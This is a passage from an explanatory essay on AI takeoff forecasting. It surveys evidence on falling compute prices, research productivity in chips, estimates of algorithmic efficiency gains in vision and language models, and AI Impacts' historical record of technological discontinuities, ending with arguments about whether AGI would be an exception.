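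Growth in raw computing capacity can also understate progress, because the capacity to run AI agents depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, as well as on raw capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that in one year, raw capacity grew 2.6 times and the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times.

*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, puts the long-run improvement in computation per dollar at a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. Over 60 years, that compounds to a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁰, so a calculation that cost a billion dollars at the start would cost about three cents at the end. At 1.4 a year the total would be about 6 × 10⁸, and at 1.6 about 2 × 10¹², so a small error in the annual rate changes the sixty-year total by a factor of about 50 or more.

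The price of computation is falling no faster now than it did in the 1950s. The current growth of 49% a year is a logarithmic rate of about 40%, slightly below Nordhaus's average since 1945 and well below his figures for the two decades after 1985. The two series measure different things, so the gap may not mean that progress has slowed. But if better computers had been speeding up the improvement of computers, the price should by now be falling faster.

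### Eighteen times the research effort

Why didn't the price fall faster, when chip designers had better computers every year? Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, approached this by measuring how much research went into each doubling of chip density. They started from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity stayed the same, a constant number of researchers would produce the same percentage growth every year, and doubling their number would double the growth rate.

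"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" based its growth rate on the number of transistors on a chip, which had doubled about every two years since 1971, a logarithmic rate of 35% a year. To estimate the number of researchers, the paper added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. It used patents to estimate how much of the spending at conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung went to semiconductors. It then divided the total by the average income of men with a college degree. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, although some of the money paid for equipment.

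Between 1971 and 2014 the chip industry's research effort rose 18-fold, while transistor density kept doubling every two years. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. Other ways of counting the industry's research gave factors between 8 and 26. Counting Intel alone gave nearly 350, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's growth.

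Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the paper, argues that the need for more people is unsurprising, because going from 32 million times the original density to 64 million is a vastly larger step than going from one to two. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, saying that a more accurate title would be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is the right question for the takeoff debate, because a takeoff depends on whether doubling times shrink, stay the same or lengthen.

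Their figures also show how strong a loop of computers improving computers would have to be to keep chip density doubling at the same pace. They write the growth rate of density as αA^(−β)S, where A is chip density, S is the number of researchers, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly research gets harder. Research productivity fell by about 7% a year while density grew by 35%, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. Each doubling of density multiplies research productivity by 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, so the industry needs about 15% more research effort to make the next doubling as quickly as the last.

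If the industry had kept the same number of researchers as in 1971, S would be fixed and the equation would give A = (1 + βgt)^(1/β), where g is the initial growth rate and t is the time in years. After 43 years, density would have risen by (1 + 0.2 × 0.35 × 43)⁵, or about a thousandfold, whereas it actually rose about three-millionfold. By 2014 each doubling would have taken eight years instead of two.

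This calculation already includes any help the researchers got from computers. Better simulations and automatic layout tools raised research productivity by letting each researcher do more, but productivity still fell overall. The figures don't separate that help from the growing difficulty of the work, and they don't show whether Yudkowsky's guess that computers a hundred times as powerful would speed Intel up by only 6% was right. Tyler's loop existed, but the figures show that it was too weak to keep density growing exponentially by itself, and companies made up the difference by hiring more researchers.

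Chip sales also created a feedback loop, in which better chips brought in money to hire more researchers, who made better chips. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research grew so fast because chips have so many uses, and demand for better ones justified the rising cost of research. But the supply of researchers limits this loop, since their number can't grow at 7% a year indefinitely. If research effort stopped growing so fast, progress in chips would slow too.

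By the same estimates, progress in chips might accelerate if machines could do the researchers' work. Computer chips had almost the lowest β of the cases for which Bloom and colleagues estimated it. For the US economy as a whole, β was 3.4, which means that each doubling of productivity makes the next one about ten times as hard. Each doubling of chip density makes the next only 15% harder. If research effort grew in proportion to density, it would double each time density did, and the growth rate would increase as A^0.8, where A is chip density. Growth would then be hyperbolic, much as in Yudkowsky's model of researchers who run on their own chips.

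So the record is evidence that no explosion has happened so far, but not that chip research is too hard for one to happen. The equation assumes that extra researchers of any kind can replace the ones the industry hired, and that factories and test chips don't limit the speed of progress. It also assumes that β stays at 0.2 as transistors approach the size of a few atoms, where progress could get harder much faster than it did between 1971 and 2014.

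### How much computation AI developers used

The price of computation doesn't determine how much people use. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, by Sevilla and colleagues (2022), gathered the training compute of 123 milestone AI systems, the earliest from the 1950s. It divides their history into a Pre Deep Learning Era, a Deep Learning Era and a Large-Scale Era. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, spread through the field after about 2010. Until then, the training compute of milestone systems doubled roughly every 20 months, and afterwards it doubled about every six. The Large-Scale Era began around 2015, when companies started training some models with far more computation than the rest.

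The growth has not slowed since then. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, for a total rise of about 10,000-fold.

Before 2010, the computation used to train record systems doubled every 20 months, or grew 1.5 times a year. Computation was getting cheaper at about the same rate, so developers could have trained each record system for about as much money as the last. Use grew faster from 2010 because developers began to spend more, not because chips began to improve faster.

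Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, calculates how much of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. If training compute doubles every six months, it grows 16-fold in two years. Moore's law, which he takes as a doubling every two years, accounts for a factor of two. The remaining factor of eight must come from spending, which therefore nearly triples each year.

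Epoch's newer figures give a similar split. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, which leaves an annual factor of about 1.4 for better chips, close to the measured improvement in price-performance. Counted in doublings, spending accounts for a little over three-quarters of the growth. Genewein and colleagues use a longer period and a broader measure of investment, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year. On their figures, spending accounts for about two-thirds of the growth.

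If budgets had stayed flat in 2020, the 10,000-fold rise that took about six years would have taken about 23 at the current rate of improvement in chips. How long the rapid growth lasts therefore depends on how long companies can keep multiplying their spending, which depends on the cost and supply of hardware. The role of spending also complicates the argument from history, because the decades of steady growth that Tyler and Naam describe happened while prices fell and AI budgets stayed fairly stable. Since 2010 the field has grown mainly because investors raised their estimate of its value, and they could raise or lower it again.

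### Steady prices and sudden uses

Since 1945, the price of computation has fallen by an average of 20% to 50% a year, depending on the decade. The price series contain no precedent for a hundredfold fall in one year, so a takeoff that needed one would be unlikely unless a new kind of device cut the price as sharply as electronics did in the 1940s.

A steady fall in the price of computation does not limit how much a developer can use for a single system. Raising the budget for one training run tenfold immediately provides an increase in computation that would otherwise take nearly six years of falling chip prices. Whether other developers see this as a jump depends on how much they are spending. Computation used for training is currently growing fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase equals only about 17 months of growth.

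Inferring what computers can do from the price of computation is even harder. Nordhaus's index compares machines on tasks that the machines of the time could perform. The test programs of 2000 include a simulation of quantum chromodynamics, the physics of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, which nobody would have put in a benchmark in 1966. Adding a task to the tests when it first becomes possible doesn't change the index. The price of computation can fall at the same rate every year while the price of doing a particular task drops from prohibitive to trivial within a few years.

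Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected what it cost to run language models on standard tests and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Chips were getting cheaper by a factor of only about 1.5 a year, so chip prices alone would not have predicted most of the decline.

An enormous rise in computation can also have little effect. Nordhaus estimated that in the middle of the twentieth century, about one unit of computer power, equal to one clerk with a pencil, supported each hour of work in the United States. By 2005, about a trillion units did. Output per hour rose far less than that, and Nordhaus thought the value of an extra computation had probably fallen about as fast as its price. People used the first computers for the calculations they needed most, such as the design of atomic weapons, and later ones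 for purposes that hadn't been worth the money before. Computers, software and office equipment also made up only 0.1% of the country's capital in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000, so even very fast progress in computing could add little to economic growth until late in the century.

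## How much of the progress came from better algorithms

Cheaper chips explain only part of the growth in what a dollar of computing can do. Much of the rest comes from algorithmic progress, the software side of effective compute. This matters to Tyler's argument because most of his examples concern software. The steady growth he describes might well continue if algorithms improved through many small refinements. But if most of the improvement came from a few inventions, the next one could cause a jump that no one could predict from past averages.

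### Two ways to measure it

The direct way to measure progress in algorithms is to run an old program and a new one on the same machine and time them on the same task. With neural networks, researchers usually train the old design and the new one to the same chosen score and count the operations each needs. Such a test isolates the effect of the software, but an old design may never reach a score that a new one reaches easily.

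Researchers can instead use results that developers have already published. They record each model's release date, training compute and score, then fit an equation that estimates the effects of more compute and a later date separately. One equation can cover hundreds of models. But compute and methods improved together, so researchers may attribute some of the effect of one to the other.

Suppose a developer needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score today, and the compute needed halves every eight months. After two years, or three halvings, the requirement falls to an eighth, or 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP. After ten years, or fifteen halvings, it falls to about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The annual reduction is a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If chips also provide 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, the cost of reaching the score falls about fourfold a year. A developer who kept using 10²⁴ FLOP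 would have eight times as much effective compute after two years.

### Before deep learning

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace compared how much hardware and software contributed to progress in fields including chess, Go, physics simulation and mixed-integer programming. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes her conclusion that algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as hardware. Most algorithmic improvements were small, and their combined progress was fairly smooth from year to year.

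These figures required a lot of judgment. For chess, Grace estimated how much a doubling of hardware raises a program's rating, then credited software with all the improvement that Moore's law couldn't explain. Any error in the hardware estimate also affects the estimate for software. She also suggested treating her results as optimistic, because people pay more attention to problems on which progress is fast.

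Mixed-integer programming allows a cleaner test. It means finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft on each route. Robert Bixby, the head of the software company Gurobi, compared successive releases of commercial programs on the same hardware, using 1,892 problems from universities and industry. Hernandez and Brown plotted his results by release date and found that speed had doubled every 13 months for 21 years. That is a speedup of almost 700,000-fold, compared with about 1,500-fold from Moore's law over the same period.

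Bixby had a commercial interest in showing fast progress, and Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field that had improved as much. They also attributed some of the smoothness to his combining many problems of different difficulty. A new release might solve one kind of problem a thousand times faster and barely change the total.

Progress looks much more uneven when researchers examine one problem at a time. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), by Sherry and Thompson, surveyed families of algorithms, each containing the known methods for one problem. Many families barely improved after their first algorithm, while others improved greatly. In the 1970s computer scientists started 23 new families and improved 34% of the existing ones. Both rates fell in later decades, perhaps because some algorithms had reached their theoretical limit or people had already found the easy improvements.

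The gain from a better algorithm can depend heavily on the size of the problem, as sorting shows. Many simple methods take about n² steps to sort a list of n items, while quicksort, from the early 1960s, takes about n log n on average. That is roughly 15 times fewer steps for a hundred items and about 50,000 times fewer for a million. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, they would take 23 years to achieve the larger gain.

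### From AlexNet to language models

AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, set off the wave of interest in deep learning by recognizing images more accurately than any earlier system. Hernandez and Brown trained later designs until they matched its accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To match it, a design had to include the right label among five guesses for 79.1% of the images. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Moore's law gave an 11-fold improvement over the same period. The algorithmic improvement came in five steps, ranging from a factor of about 1.2 to a factor of 4.3, so no single invention accounted for most of it.

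The exact figure depends on small choices. AlexNet came within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a factor of 30 instead of 44.

The choice of target can matter even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), by Erdil and Besiroglu, calculates that the measured rate might vary about tenfold with the score chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why. An old design can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, so better algorithms seem to have contributed little. It might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, which makes algorithms seem to have contributed nearly everything. However, Hernandez and Brown tried one harder target and found a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as before.

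Hernandez and Brown's method also leaves out the moment when a jump would be most likely. It measures progress only after some system has reached the target, so it doesn't count AlexNet's own advantage over the methods of 2011. Such omissions could be large. They suggest that an earlier game-playing system might have needed a thousand times as much compute or more to match AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go.

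For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used the statistical method in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a known equation for a model's loss L, its average error in predicting the next piece of text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. They then replaced N and D with effective values that grow over time:

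N_eff = N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year, Y₀ is a base year, and a and b are the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each word of training text more effective. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a fixed loss falls at a rate of a + b per year. When fitted to models from 2012 to 2023, the equation gave a halving time of about eight months, which is a reduction of roughly 22,000-fold over about a decade.

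The equation assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho concedes that this is clearly false. He cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

### Small refinements and the transformer

It is hard to say which inventions made language models 22,000 times as efficient. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. Before that, researchers often used LSTMs, which process text one word after another. To identify the inventions responsible for the gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older versions, and measured how much more compute it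 then needed.

Most components made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicts a total of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9. Even with published estimates for improvements the experiments left out, such as better data, the total came to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

The missing factor might come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes and found that the loss above the irreducible minimum followed a power law in training compute C:

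L − E = A·C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. For equal loss, the ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute therefore grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The measured advantage was 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. At the compute budgets of 2017, it would have been about 77-fold.

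Developers also learned to divide their compute better between larger models and more training text. This method, called Chinchilla scaling after a 2022 model, also brings larger gains in larger runs. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets gives a factor of 352 for the move from LSTMs to early transformers, 3.7 for Chinchilla scaling, and 2.6 for everything else. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. Measured in doublings, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total gain and Chinchilla scaling for most of the rest.

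These figures are extrapolated from experiments that used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP per model to runs about ten thousand times as large or more. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, even if the curves still matched the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning large transformers than large LSTMs. In most of these variations, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling still account for more than half of the gain.

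By contrast, Genewein and colleagues attribute the improvement in efficiency largely to many incremental changes, not to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. The record in image recognition fits their view, since five moderate steps produced the whole 44-fold gain. For language models, the experiments are stronger evidence for a few large steps, even though they rely on extrapolation, because they measured how much the smaller changes contributed.

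The larger steps may matter even more than these experiments suggest. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that puts the gain at 7-fold for runs of 10²² FLOP and another that puts it at 20-fold for runs of 10²⁰. Their estimates differ, but both studies found that the gain grows with scale.

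### Better data

Most measurements of algorithmic progress also include improvements in training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data accounts for most of the measured progress. Developers used to train on raw web pages but now filter their text heavily and add text written by other models. Millidge also thought that new training methods and designs had recently begun to contribute more.

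Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published training recipe and a public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of old and new recipes and texts, and compared scores on ten fairly easy tests. With 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while better recipes reduced it by a factor of only 3.7. Together they improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, much less than the 44 obtained by multiplying the two separate gains.

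Results for small models may exaggerate the importance of data. A small model can't absorb much, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from almost anything useful. Patel and Han also think that better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, because they prevented the failures that occur as models and computer clusters grow. These improvements save few operations in a small experiment, but without them a developer couldn't use a larger budget.

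### Estimates from 1.6 to 60 times a year

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They assumed that a model's score rises with the logarithm of its training compute F:

score = k·log F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models of the same generation share a training recipe. These estimates averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

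Small errors in k change this result a great deal. The Llama 2 models gave a k of 0.20, which implies a fourfold annual fall, while the Llama 3.1 models gave 0.12, which implies a twentyfold fall. Ho and colleagues therefore give a range of 1 to 50 for the annual factor. Their equation also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in runs of every size, which Gundlach's experiments contradict.

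The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, gives a higher estimate. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate at 16 to 60 times a year. The paper draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that used training compute most efficiently. It also counts gains from post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from large amounts of text.

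Lines of this kind often pass through very few points. In Ho's most extreme example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the improvement over a year would be 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold.

Catching up with an existing model may also be easier than building the first of its kind. A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation reduces the compute needed to copy a capability but not the compute needed to reach it for the first time. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate for this reason.

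| Source | What it compares | Annual fall in compute for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models trained with recipes and data from 2019 to 2025 | 1.57× |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small-scale experiments extrapolated to the budgets of 2023 | 2.1× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Published language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
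| Ho and colleagues | Combined test scores of leading models | 6× (1–50×) |
| MIRI | Most compute-efficient models, 2023–2025, with post-training | 16–60× |

The lowest estimates come mostly from experiments that train old and new designs directly. These isolate the effect of software better, but researchers can afford them only at small scale, where some of the gains don't appear. The highest estimates come mostly from published results, which cover large models but mix the effects of algorithms with those of data, distillation and differences between developers. The highest estimates also cover the most recent years, so progress may have sped up. Ho's best guess, in his essay for Epoch AI, is about 10-fold a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2- and 50-fold.

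Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months: the figure for language models from 2012 to 2023, a guess by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, and a figure from *The Price of Progress*. But the last comes from the price of running open models, which could fall quickly even if training them became no more efficient.

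Estimates differ on how much of the progress came from better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues combine a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency with their figures for chip prices and spending, which implies that effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. Algorithms account for 45% of that growth, measured in doublings. The share would be about a quarter if Patel and Han's rate applied to the largest models, and nearly two-thirds at Ho's best guess. Algorithms have contributed more than cheaper chips under all three estimates.

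### A sudden invention with a gradual effect

On the eight-month trend, the transformer's 77-fold gain at 2017 budgets equaled a little over four years of progress, well short of AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate jump. But that trend includes the transformer itself. In Gundlach's reconstruction, everything apart from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling improved efficiency 2.6-fold between 2017 and 2023, or about 17% a year. If algorithms had improved at that rate before 2017, the transformer's gain would have equaled about 27 years of progress.

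The size of the jump also depends on which earlier system the transformer is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain LSTM of the kind available in 2012. Hernandez and Brown found that the transformer needed 61 times less compute for translation than a system from three years earlier, but only nine times less than one from the year before, because other improvements had already produced much of the saving. If the compute needed halves every eight months, a ninefold reduction takes about two years. The transformer achieved it in one, which put it about a year ahead of the trend.

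Much of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM came later, as developers trained larger models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, would seem to improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs even if nobody invented anything new. Under their assumptions, the same series would show no improvement relative to ordinary transformers. The smooth trend in algorithmic progress may therefore partly reflect the smooth growth of compute.

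If the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, algorithmic progress would slow without growth in compute. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper, Forethought estimates that efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute budgets grew, but would have improved only 155-fold if every model had used 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of that smaller gain would still have come from the transformer. Even refinements that work equally well at every scale partly depend on hardware, because faster computers let researchers try more ideas in the same time, as Brundage (2015) points out in *Modeling Progress in AI*.

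Dependence on scale could also make a future jump larger. If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, its advantage over the LSTM at that year's budgets would have been 352-fold instead of 77-fold. Forethought doubts that such an improvement could stay hidden for long, because at a large enough scale even a badly built transformer would easily beat the best LSTM. Growing budgets should therefore make important algorithms easier to find. Gundlach and colleagues, however, warn that such a method might look unremarkable, or even worse than existing ones, in the small experiments researchers use to choose between ideas. Its advantage would appear only when a developer risked a large training run on it, and much of the gain could then arrive at once.

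## How often other technologies have jumped

The transformer is only one invention in one field, so it is weak evidence about how often jumps happen. Researchers at AI Impacts studied other technologies, from bridges and guns to superconductors, to find out how often progress has jumped and why.

### Collecting the cases

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers gathered about ninety leads by posting questions on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty for examples of sudden progress, and searching Google Images for graphs that rose abruptly. For each lead they pursued, they looked for a quantity that people cared about and had recorded over time. A claim that fishing hooks suddenly became much stronger, for example, might have led them to data on the strength of hooks, their yearly cost, or the number of fish one hook could catch. Many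 leads failed for lack of data, and about fifty remained unexamined or unfinished. The published results cover 38 trends in about 21 areas.

For each new record, the researchers decided what the earlier rate of progress had been. They assumed a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data very clearly followed another shape, and they preferred the exponential in doubtful cases. They chose where the current trend began and took the average rate from there to the previous record. They kept the old rate after one unusually fast step but started a new trend after two in a row.

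Many of the jumps they calculated were unremarkable, because a new point often misses the trend line when the earlier data are sparse or noisy. They used judgment rather than a numerical rule to decide whether a jump was robust.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) lists 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 of them worth at least a century, but classes only 20 of the 88 as robust. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. Ten of these events caused a robust jump of a century or more, and five caused a robust jump of ten to a hundred years. The other 48 departed from trends that were too unclear for the departure to mean much.

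| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
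| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

### What produced the largest jumps

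Before 1858, a message from New York to London went by ship and took over a week. The telegraph already worked on land, but nobody had managed to run a cable across an ocean. The first working cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* records that it lasted only six weeks. The cable sent about six words an hour, so a message of more than 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The jump of 2,085 years is for a message of 140 characters and does not apply to long letters.

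Aircraft crossed a similar threshold in 1919. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner of 1909. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But a plane needed a range of about 1,600 miles to cross nonstop, and by the time planes could fly that far, they were about four times as fast as the best liners. The record for Atlantic crossing speed therefore jumped in a single day, even though planes had become faster gradually over sixteen years.

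Grace found the same pattern in missiles, where physics made the jump even larger. A ballistic missile flies unpowered most of the way, like a thrown stone, so it must travel at about 7,000 knots or more to cross the Atlantic. The fastest aircraft to have crossed by 1945 flew at 288 knots. Someone who tracked rocket speeds separately from plane speeds could have predicted that the crossing record would jump as soon as rockets had the range.

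Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest jumps on the list. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, the best rating rose from around 0.5 to 2, or two doublings. The first nuclear weapons had a rating of about 4,500, another eleven doublings, which would have taken more than 5,500 years at that pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years. Extending the earlier trend as a straight line instead of an exponential would put it at about three million years.

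The jump in nuclear weapons had several causes. Fission releases far more energy per kilogram than any chemical reaction, and it needs a critical mass to sustain a chain reaction, so engineers could not start with a weak version and improve it. Most physicists did not consider such weapons plausible until about 1939, by which time they were worth developing on a huge scale. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* estimates that the United States spent roughly 1% of a year's economic output on them within a few years. It suggests that the government may have spent so much because it could already see how large the gain would be.

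Other jumps had little to do with new knowledge. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that large was a good idea. Its holds were never full, and it ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, against a previous record of about one mile, but it was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive. The German army wanted it to frighten Parisians. Engineers could perhaps have built such a gun much earlier if anybody had wanted one.

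A jump often came with a lasting change of pace. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discoveries of 1986 and 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that somebody should check. If the connection is real, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

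### Chess, image recognition and telecommunications

Only two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither contains a jump of ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a 2008 rating about four years ahead of the trend stands out on the graph. AlexNet was a few years ahead of earlier entries in the ImageNet contest, but the researchers had only two years of earlier results, too few to establish a trend.

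AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jumps in three measures of telecommunications either. A later note on the page says it contains uncorrected errors, which probably don't affect that conclusion. One of the measures, the amount of information a system can carry multiplied by the distance it can carry it, covers 1840 to 2015. That period includes both Atlantic telegraph cables, which put short messages more than a thousand years ahead of the earlier trend but made no visible jump in this broader measure.

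The list of 38 trends omits Go programs and computing power, two cases where this debate most needs evidence. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an independent investigation by Nuño Sempere, notes that AI Impacts had called Go programs a particularly important case to check, with an adjustment for hardware. Nordhaus's averages suggest that computing power may have jumped in the 1940s. Without Go, the finding that AI has progressed smoothly rests on one long series about chess and one very short series about photographs.

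### Why the count is not a base rate

A robust jump of a century or more occurred in 32% of the trends, but that doesn't mean AI has a 32% chance of one. The researchers looked for technologies that people remembered as abrupt, so they describe the figure as a loose upper bound for technology in general. The true rate could still be higher, because they studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

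The 32% also applies to whole histories, some of them thousands of years long. The average trend had a 0.1% chance of such a jump each year, or about 1% per decade. AI Impacts also gives a pooled rate of about 0.02% a year, which is lower because a few trends include millennia of poor data. Yet these rare jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in the average trend, so their frequency is much more reassuring than their share of progress.

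The count also depends on the metric. The researchers found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for trends that measured one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 per trend for the others. Anyone can define more metrics of this kind. Three closely related measures of crossing the Atlantic supplied four of the ten largest events. By contrast, nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosive power cheaper. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this may be because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most and usually find plenty of small ones, which would keep progress in those measures smooth.

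Old records are especially unreliable. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was between 10 and 25 years ahead of its trend, while two obscure gins of 1747 and 1788 each seem to be more than a thousand years ahead, probably because records of earlier machines are missing. The size of a jump also depends on the choice of curve, as it did for the *Great Eastern*.

Another way of choosing cases gives a different impression. A table in *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a LessWrong discussion, covers the histories of many technologies and marks petroleum, printing and spaceflight as big jumps. AI Impacts measured printing and found no clear jump. The price of books fell sharply after Gutenberg, but it had fallen about as much not long before, when paper replaced parchment. Printing had a clearer effect on book production, whose doubling time shortened from 104 years to 43. People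 may remember a technology as a jump because it was important, even if its effects built up over centuries.

### Arguments that human-level AI would be an exception

Even if jumps are rare in general, AI might be unusually prone to them. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) reviews the arguments that it is. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The review finds none of the arguments convincing but treats the question as open. It starts from a base rate of jumps that it calls extremely low, and the researchers had by then verified only about five jumps of ten years or more. Grace wrote in 2020 that large jumps were more common than she had previously thought, though still not that common.

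One argument is that AI will improve itself, and that growth could become so fast that people would experience it as a discontinuity. It would not strictly be one, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow strong enough to dominate the world. It would change its view if quantitative models of this loop predicted very fast growth.

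Another possibility is that researchers are missing just one insight. Evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly, so perhaps the underlying method is simple and whoever finds it will gain a great deal at once. But according to the review, people have invented many simple things before, and jumps are still rare. To support the argument, someone would have to show that intelligence is simple even compared with other inventions, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

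According to the argument from surplus hardware, researchers probably need more computation to search for a good design than to train one system, and more to train a system than to run it. When they find the right design, they would therefore have enough hardware to run an enormous number of copies. AI Impacts replies that the same is true of most software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines without causing a jump, because each copy replaces a slightly worse player.

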